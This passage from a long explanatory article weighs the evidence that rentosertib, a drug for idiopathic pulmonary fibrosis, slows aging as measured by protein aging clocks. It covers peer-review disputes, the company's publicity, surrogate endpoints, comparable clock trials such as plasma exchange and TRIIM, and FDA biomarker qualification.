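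Zhavoronkov conceded the limitation but said researchers often use senescence lists across tissues. He also said the team needed SenMayo to check its cell-culture findings, because Tang and colleagues had used the same list. The team added other lists, including CellAge, which covers genes that promote or prevent senescence in various settings. A *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer considered this a pragmatic approach that strengthened the analysis. Agreement among the lists is weaker evidence if they share many genes, but it makes an error specific to SenMayo less likely.

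The team could calculate scores for only 145 of the 1,787 pathways available in Reactome, a large database of biological processes, because the protein panel measured too few proteins from the others.

#### Seven proteins in three arms

Seven senescence-related proteins fell in all three treated arms. How strongly this supports a drug effect depends on what counts as a fall. If any decrease relative to placebo counts, chance alone would often produce this pattern. Suppose the drug does nothing and the four arms are the same size. For any one protein, there is a one in four chance that the placebo arm shows the highest average change, which would mean the protein fell in all three treated arms relative to placebo.

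The team required a list to have more than 25 proteins on the panel for a pathway analysis. By this reasoning, a list that barely qualified would have six or seven proteins that fell in every treated arm by chance. Seven would be much more impressive if each fall had to be statistically significant in each arm. But Zhavoronkov described the overall protein changes in the arm taking 30 mg once daily as negligible, which is a reason for caution.

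One of the seven is MMP10, an enzyme that breaks down material between cells. MedPath lists it among the profibrotic proteins whose decline was evidence of rentosertib's effect on IPF. The same decline was therefore taken as a sign that the drug treated the disease in the main trial and that it reduced senescence in the clock study. Both can be true because senescent cells accumulate in lungs with IPF and release proteins that contribute to scarring.

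For the same reason, a fall in senescence-related proteins can't show that the drug acts outside the lungs. The University of Minnesota says its research suggests that senescence-related proteins in blood carry molecular signatures of the organ or tissue they came from. If so, much of the fall in these patients could come from the lungs. Even a true senomorphic effect might be only part of how rentosertib treats fibrosis.

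The team also found changes in proteins that bind insulin-like growth factor, a hormone involved in growth and aging. A reviewer asked the team to confirm these changes and the senescence results with ELISA, a standard test for individual proteins. Zhavoronkov replied that the trial's protocol did not permit further experiments on the patients' samples. He now describes the findings as hypotheses for later studies to test.

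### The withdrawn overlap analysis

In an earlier draft, the team also argued for an effect on aging by comparing the proteins that rentosertib changed with the aging clocks' input proteins and with known markers of fibrosis. Many more of the changed proteins were clock inputs than fibrosis markers, which the team took as a sign that the drug does more than treat fibrosis.

A reviewer objected that this was circular. The study had already shown that rentosertib lowers the clocks' readings, which it could do only by changing proteins the clocks use. Finding that it changes such proteins adds nothing and can't show whether they changed because aging slowed or because health improved.

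The groups' different sizes make the result even less informative. The Galkin clock uses the whole panel, so every protein that the drug changes is one of its inputs. If a drug changed 326 random proteins, as many as rentosertib changed, about 251 would be inputs to the whole-body chronological formula in OrganAge's first version, but only about six would appear on a list of 50 fibrosis markers. The draft may have counted only the clocks' most important proteins, which would make the imbalance smaller, but the comparison would still favor the larger group.

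Zhavoronkov conceded to the *Nature* referees that the number of proteins alone couldn't prove a separate effect on aging, since a single fibrosis marker can strongly affect a clock's age estimate.

He also interpreted small overlaps inconsistently. He took the small number of fibrosis markers among the changed proteins as a sign of an effect beyond fibrosis. But when a referee complained that the highlighted proteins included few of those known to predict the course of IPF, he replied that a small overlap need not mean low relevance to the disease. That reply is correct, but it also undermines his argument from the small overlap with fibrosis markers.

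After the reviewer objected, Zhavoronkov agreed that the analysis was circular and removed it. He kept the UK Biobank comparison, which has a milder form of the same problem.

### The toned-down paper and the publicity

The paper changed substantially during review:

| | Draft sent to reviewers at *Nature Biotechnology* | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Said that the trial data showed "Attenuation of Aging Signatures" | Says that using clocks in the trial "supports simultaneous geroprotective assessment" |
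| Main claim | Rentosertib reduces biological age | Clocks can be built into disease trials to generate hypotheses about aging |
| First figure | How TNIK acts in cells | A proposed process for developing drugs, including the use of clocks |
| Senescence | Results "confirm senomorphic activity in humans" | Results suggest hypotheses to test |
| Difference between the 60 mg regimens | Evidence of separate effects on aging and fibrosis | An observation about biomarkers that may be spurious |

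The new title could still mislead a casual reader, who may take a geroprotective assessment to mean that researchers found an effect on aging, when it could mean only that they looked for one. The text is clearer. According to Zhavoronkov's final reply, it states that the study's weaknesses, including its small sample, short duration and reliance on computational methods, "limit our ability to conclusively claim rentosertib's human geroprotector status".

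Insilico's publicity is much less restrained. Besides the company's figure of up to six years, The Next Web reports Zhavoronkov saying that a drug that could "add 3 years to everyone's life" would bring trillions of dollars in productivity and savings. He was speaking hypothetically, but the number is close to the fall in predicted age, so readers could easily take the trial as evidence of three extra years of life. The trial did not measure lifespan, and everyone in it had IPF.

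Coverage of the drug's history also makes an effect on aging sound more likely than the record does. Garth (2026) writes in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that Insilico built aging biology into its choice of target, its choice of disease and the trial's design from the start. Insilico was interested in aging early on, but Ren and colleagues present TNIK in their abstract as an anti-fibrotic target without mentioning aging, and aging wasn't among the trial's registered objectives.

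Garth does say that agreement among the clocks isn't proof, and that the distinction between changing aging and improving the disease matters enormously. Öz likewise says that rentosertib can't yet be called an anti-aging drug and needs testing in people without IPF. Both accounts are closer to the revised paper than the company's publicity is.

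## What a change in clock reading says about later health

A fall in predicted age matters to patients only if better health follows. There is good evidence for several protein clocks, including ProtAge and PAC, that people with high predicted ages are more likely to become ill and die. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* supports this for clocks of single organs. But nobody appears to have tested, for any of the six clocks, whether lowering a person's predicted age with a drug makes illness or death less likely.

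### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of a health outcome in a trial. For example, trials of blood-pressure drugs often measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

Aging researchers want a surrogate because the alternative is so slow. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate of 65-year-olds by 26%, which is what a three-year fall on PAC would mean if the benefit were real. A trial with two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting this only after about 350 deaths:

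deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.74)² ≈ 346

If 1% of untreated participants die each year, a trial to test whether a drug reduces deaths would need about 8,000 people and five years, whereas the clock study had 42 participants and lasted 12 weeks.

A measurement can predict illness and still fail as a surrogate, because a treatment that improves the measurement may not improve health. People with type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar have more heart disease. In ACCORD, a trial of about 10,000 such people, intensive treatment lowered blood sugar more than standard treatment did, but more of the intensively treated patients died. MK-0773, an experimental drug for muscle loss, increased older women's lean mass without making their legs stronger or their walking faster.

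An aging clock could fail in similar ways. A protein it measures may be a by-product of damage, so removing the protein from the blood would leave the damage in place. Or the protein may rise with age because it helps repair the body, so a drug that reduces it would lower patients' predicted age but leave them worse off. A drug can also do harm that the clock doesn't measure. Rentosertib injured some patients' livers, and a lower predicted age would not offset that harm.

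The strongest test of a surrogate compares many randomized trials. For each drug, researchers calculate its effect on the measurement and its effect on health, and check whether the two go together. Here is an invented example with four drugs:

| Drug | Fall in predicted age | Reduction in illness if the clock is a good surrogate | Reduction in illness if it is a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 5% | 15% |
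| B | 2 years | 10% | None |
| C | 3 years | 16% | 12% |
| D | 4 years | 20% | None, and 5% more illness |

The clock could predict illness equally well among untreated people in both cases. Researchers pooled large trials of osteoporosis drugs and found that the drugs that raised hip bone density more also prevented more fractures, which supported using hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures.

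*Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* (2026) linked changes in DNA-methylation clock readings over time to survival in an Italian population study. This is more relevant to a drug trial than a single reading is, but the changes were gradual and happened without an experimental treatment. At age 50, readings rose by between 0.59 and 0.97 years per calendar year, depending on the clock, which is less than a tenth of a year in four weeks. If a drug lowers predicted age by three years in four weeks, that change is far outside this range, and there is no good reason to assume that it has the same relationship with survival.

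### Fifty-one longevity studies

Many treatments lowered clock readings before rentosertib did. In *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) collected 51 studies of drugs, diets, exercise, supplements and medical procedures, with 3,128 blood samples in all. They applied the same 16 methylation clocks to every study and compared people's readings before and after treatment. Nineteen interventions lowered predicted age, five raised it and 26 had no significant effect, which adds up to 50 rather than 51. After correction for multiple testing, 13 of the decreases and three of the increases remained significant.

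Even these counts may be too high. To classify an intervention, the team tested whether its average effect across the 16 clocks differed from zero. The clocks use the same blood samples and tend to give similar results, so 16 readings contain much less information than 16 independent results. The before-and-after comparisons also don't subtract changes in a placebo group.

The average effect was small, at 0.06 standard deviations, or about four months on a clock whose age gaps have a standard deviation of five years. Rentosertib's reported effect, a three-year fall, is much larger. It equals a full standard deviation if the patients' age gaps on ProtAge vary about as much as those of UK Biobank volunteers. Protein clocks may respond more strongly than methylation clocks, or treating a serious disease may have an unusually large effect. The trial probably also exaggerated the result because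 it had only 9 to 11 patients per arm.

#### Larger falls in sick people

The participants' health made a large difference. PCPhenoAge, a mortality-related clock, fell by an average of 0.32 standard deviations in the ten studies of people with a disease, 0.28 more than in the 41 studies of healthy people. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that sick people have more room for improvement. The pattern would also fit if clocks detect relief of disease, as a reviewer suspected in the rentosertib study.

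Drugs that block TNF, a protein that drives inflammation, had some of the most consistent effects on the clocks. In several studies of people with arthritis or inflammatory bowel disease, they lowered the readings of nearly all the newer clocks. Sehgal and colleagues take this as support for using the drugs to prevent harmful aging in people with autoimmune disorders. But the drugs also treat the inflammation that makes these patients ill, so, as in the rentosertib trial, it is unclear whether the lower readings reflect slower aging or improvement in the disease.

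Clocks can also fail to detect a benefit. Quitting smoking lowers the risk of early death, yet only one of the newer, more reliable clocks showed a significant fall in biological age in people who quit. None of them showed a significant fall after gastric bypass surgery, although a score for metabolic health improved. Researchers who relied on those clocks in a trial could have dismissed a useful treatment.

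*Turning back time*, a review of treatments that lower readings on the newer methylation clocks, includes a statin and a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. Large trials have shown that both types of drug prevent heart attacks. If the investigators stored blood from those trials, researchers could compare each drug's effect on the clocks with its known effect on health, without waiting for new participants to fall ill.

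#### When several clocks agree

Mortality clocks and pace-of-aging clocks responded most consistently across the 51 studies, while the older chronological clocks rose or fell sporadically. In the rentosertib trial, the arm taking 60 mg once daily showed the opposite pattern.

Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, propose three signs that a change is more than noise: clocks with little measurement error respond, mortality or pace-of-aging clocks respond, and several clocks move in the same direction. They took three studies in which a single clock had fallen after treatment and applied 11 more clocks to each. None of the added clocks confirmed the fall, and in a study of folic acid and vitamin B12, ten of the 11 tended to rise.

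By these criteria, the result for 60 mg once daily is mixed, because several clocks agreed but the mortality clocks did not respond. The result for 30 mg twice daily probably comes closer to meeting all three. This comparison is rough because the criteria come from methylation clocks. Sehgal and colleagues also look for the same pattern in a second study of the same treatment, but rentosertib does not yet have one.

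Meeting the criteria doesn't show that aging has changed, either. Borrus and colleagues derived them from events they expected to raise biological age, including major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19. The surgery samples were only a day apart, so a rise in a clock surely reflects, at least in part, the body's immediate reaction to the operation. Adjusting for the mix of cell types in the blood removed 77% of the typical clock's change after surgery. Borrus and colleagues acknowledge that even a robust change in a clock may not mean a longer or healthier life. They also point out that no treatment has definitively been shown to extend human lifespan, so there is no proven anti-aging drug to test a clock on.

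### The plasma-exchange trial

As in the rentosertib trial, an early fall in predicted age faded in a trial of plasma exchange, reported by Fuentealba, Kiprov and colleagues (2025) in *Multi‐Omics Analysis Reveals Biomarkers That Contribute to Biological Age Rejuvenation*. In plasma exchange, a machine separates out a person's plasma and replaces it with a protein solution. Forty-two generally healthy people, nearly all over 50, completed the trial. They received plasma exchange in paired sessions, paired sessions with donor antibodies added, single monthly sessions, or a sham procedure. The team took blood before the first, fourth and sixth sessions and applied 36 methylation clocks to the samples.

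By the second sample, average predicted age had fallen by 2.61 years in the group that also received antibodies and by 1.32 years in the monthly group. By the third sample, no group differed significantly from the sham group. The size and timing of these changes resemble the rentosertib results, though this trial used methylation clocks.

The evidence is weak, however. The organizers assigned people to groups in the order they applied, filling the shorter treatment groups first, rather than at random. Most clock readings already differed between the groups before treatment. After correction for multiple testing, no single clock changed significantly from baseline within any group. People given donor antibodies also had large shifts in the types of immune cell in their blood, which can alter methylation clock readings.

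Fuentealba and colleagues suggest that the body may have compensated for repeated treatment, because people in one group whose predicted age fell more by the second sample tended to see it rise more by the third. Random error also produces this pattern. If a person's second reading is two years too low by chance, the first change looks two years better than it was and the next looks two years worse. With independent errors of equal size and no real change, the two measured changes have a correlation of −0.5. The sham group showed no such correlation, which counts slightly against random error as the explanation, but that group had only about ten people.

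The trial did not assess whether participants functioned or felt better. *Plasma-based strategies for systemic rejuvenation*, a critique of this line of research, warns that changes in methylation clocks may reflect temporary disturbances and recommends treating them as exploratory.

### TRIIM as a precedent

Zhavoronkov's chosen precedent for the fading was TRIIM, which Fahy, Brooke and colleagues (2019), in *Reversal of epigenetic aging and immunosenescent trends in humans*, designed to regrow the thymus. Nine men aged 51 to 65 took growth hormone, the hormone DHEA and the diabetes drug metformin for a year. There was no placebo group. The team used four methylation clocks, and the age gaps changed as follows:

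| Clock | After 9 months of treatment | After 12 months of treatment | 6 months after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath | −1.1 years | −2.5 years | −0.9 years |
| Hannum | −0.9 years | −2.8 years | −2.3 years |
| PhenoAge | −2.2 years | −3.7 years | −2.1 years |
| GrimAge | −0.5 years | −2.2 years | −2.1 years |

The published TRIIM results don't support Zhavoronkov's statement to the *Nature* referees that TRIIM had also observed faster epigenetic aging after prolonged treatment. The average age gap fell on all four clocks while the men took the drugs, and it fell faster in the last three months than before. It moved back toward baseline only after treatment stopped, and hardly at all on GrimAge. In the rentosertib trial, the effect began to fade while patients were still taking the drug. TRIIM is therefore a poor precedent for the rentosertib trial, and the plasma-exchange trial is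 a closer one.

TRIIM also provides only limited evidence that treatment lowered predicted age. The trial had no placebo group, so Fahy and colleagues had to assume that an untreated man's predicted age would rise by one year per year. The InCHIANTI figures suggest that this is wrong for some clocks. At age 50, GrimAge readings rose by only 0.65 years per year, so the age gap would have fallen by about 0.35 years over the trial even without treatment. That is a small part of the 2.2-year fall, but it adds to the uncertainty of a nine-person study. The six-month follow-up was even smaller because it included only the first of two groups of volunteers.

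Fahy and colleagues described their GrimAge result as an increase in predicted human lifespan. This treats the clock as a surrogate for lifespan, which nobody had yet shown it to be. The registry entry for the follow-up trial, *Thymus Regeneration, Immunorestoration, and Insulin Mitigation Extension Trial (TRIIM-X)*, adds established clinical measures and risk factors for frailty, heart disease and other conditions, which should be better indicators of health.

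None of these trials is directly comparable to the protein-clock results for rentosertib. Methylation clocks use methylation in the DNA of blood cells, whereas blood proteins come from organs throughout the body. A drug that heals the lungs could change many of these proteins but barely change methylation in blood cells.

### The dispute over causes

A *Nature* referee objected that the study didn't resolve whether the proteins in these clocks help cause aging or merely accompany it, and saw little evidence that blood-protein clocks capture causes. Zhavoronkov agreed that this is a fundamental limitation of all aging-clock studies, but argued that agreement among the clocks, the senescence markers and the pathway analyses gave more confidence than a single marker would.

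The editors of *Nature Biotechnology* asked another reviewer to assess that exchange, and this reviewer thought the referee had demanded too much. In the reviewer's view, a biomarker can be useful in medicine without being a cause, as long as it is reproducible, technically robust and able to predict meaningful outcomes in different settings. The editors agreed and dropped the requirement for causality. The revised paper presents the clocks as candidate biomarkers that may track both harmful processes and the body's attempts to compensate for them.

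Both positions are reasonable for different uses of a clock. A doctor who wants to identify people at high risk doesn't need to know whether the proteins cause anything. Predicting risk in untreated people isn't enough to judge a drug, though, because the drug may change the proteins without changing the risk. To rule this out, researchers need trials in which the drug's effect on the clock matches its effect on health, but they don't need a full causal account of every protein. The different settings the reviewer mentions could include such trials, but the six clocks have not yet been tested in any.

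Xiao and colleagues discuss protein clocks as possible response biomarkers, a less demanding role in which they show that a treatment has had some biological effect. The rentosertib results fit this role much better than that of a surrogate, although they still need replication.

### Reactions in September 2026

The experts quoted when the study appeared were mostly cautious about the drug and more positive about the method. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and author of a book on healthy aging who was not involved in the work, told the New York Times that rentosertib looked encouraging but that there was still no definitive trial. Evelyne Bischof, a longevity medicine specialist and professor at Tel Aviv University, said that researchers would use these methods in future trials, according to The Star's reprint. Her comment supports using clocks in trials but leaves open whether rentosertib slows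 aging.

Gladyshev, whose group built OrganAge, cautioned that the sample was small, that clocks are not always reliable and that the effect might be specific to people with IPF. He also said this was the first study to show clearly that predicted biological age can fall. That claim is harder to accept, because several of the interventions that Sehgal and colleagues examined had lowered methylation clock readings in more than one study. It is more defensible if it refers only to protein clocks.

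Medical Economics' *AI-designed drug could slow aging* (2026) reports that the published paper acknowledges the clocks can't separate aging from fibrosis, and says confirmation would require studies outside IPF.

### From exploratory endpoint to qualified biomarker

In Zhavoronkov's blueprint, researchers would first add clocks to trials of drugs for particular diseases as exploratory endpoints, which are measurements that don't determine whether a trial has succeeded. If the clocks showed a promising change, researchers would then test the drug in people without the original disease, in studies designed around aging. He also recommends that future trials include clocks based on other kinds of molecules.

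This is a sensible way to find candidates, and it costs little when a trial is already collecting blood. It would be more convincing if investigators named the clocks, the visit and the statistical threshold before the trial began, which the rentosertib team could not do because the clocks came later. Asking for consent to molecular research at enrollment would also help keep patients in the analysis. Zhavoronkov lists consent among the practical obstacles to using clocks in trials, along with regulation and preclinical validation.

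He defended the study's size by comparing it with 22 trials of rapamycin, a drug that many aging researchers study. Those trials had a median of 38 participants and a median length of 82 days. A reviewer agreed that this was a fair point but said it didn't remove the limitation. Such small trials may be normal in aging research, but they can't show whether a change in a clock leads to better health.

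The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies biomarkers for use in drug development through its Biomarker Qualification Program. Applicants submit a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the full evidence. The FDA qualifies a biomarker only for a stated purpose, called its context of use, and any drug developer can then use it for that purpose. A protein clock would be much easier to qualify for selecting high-risk trial volunteers, which mainly requires good forecasts, than as a substitute for measuring illness or death. Using it as a substitute requires evidence that changes in the clock reading caused by treatment lead to changes in health.

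### The phase 3 trial

The phase 3 trial of rentosertib, planned for 320 patients over 52 weeks, began treatment on September 9, 2026, two days after the clock study appeared. There appears to be no public statement on whether the investigators are collecting blood for aging clocks.

If they are, the trial could repeat the comparison with placebo in a much larger group. It could also show whether patients whose predicted age falls early keep more of their lung function, though even a strong link might arise because patients who were healthier to begin with did better on both measures. The trial is also too small to settle the question of survival. If 20% of patients died within the year, there would be about 64 deaths, but roughly 350 are needed to detect a 26% reduction reliably, and people well enough to join a trial will probably die at a lower rate. Because every participant has IPF,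 the trial can't show whether a lower predicted age would protect people who don't have the disease.
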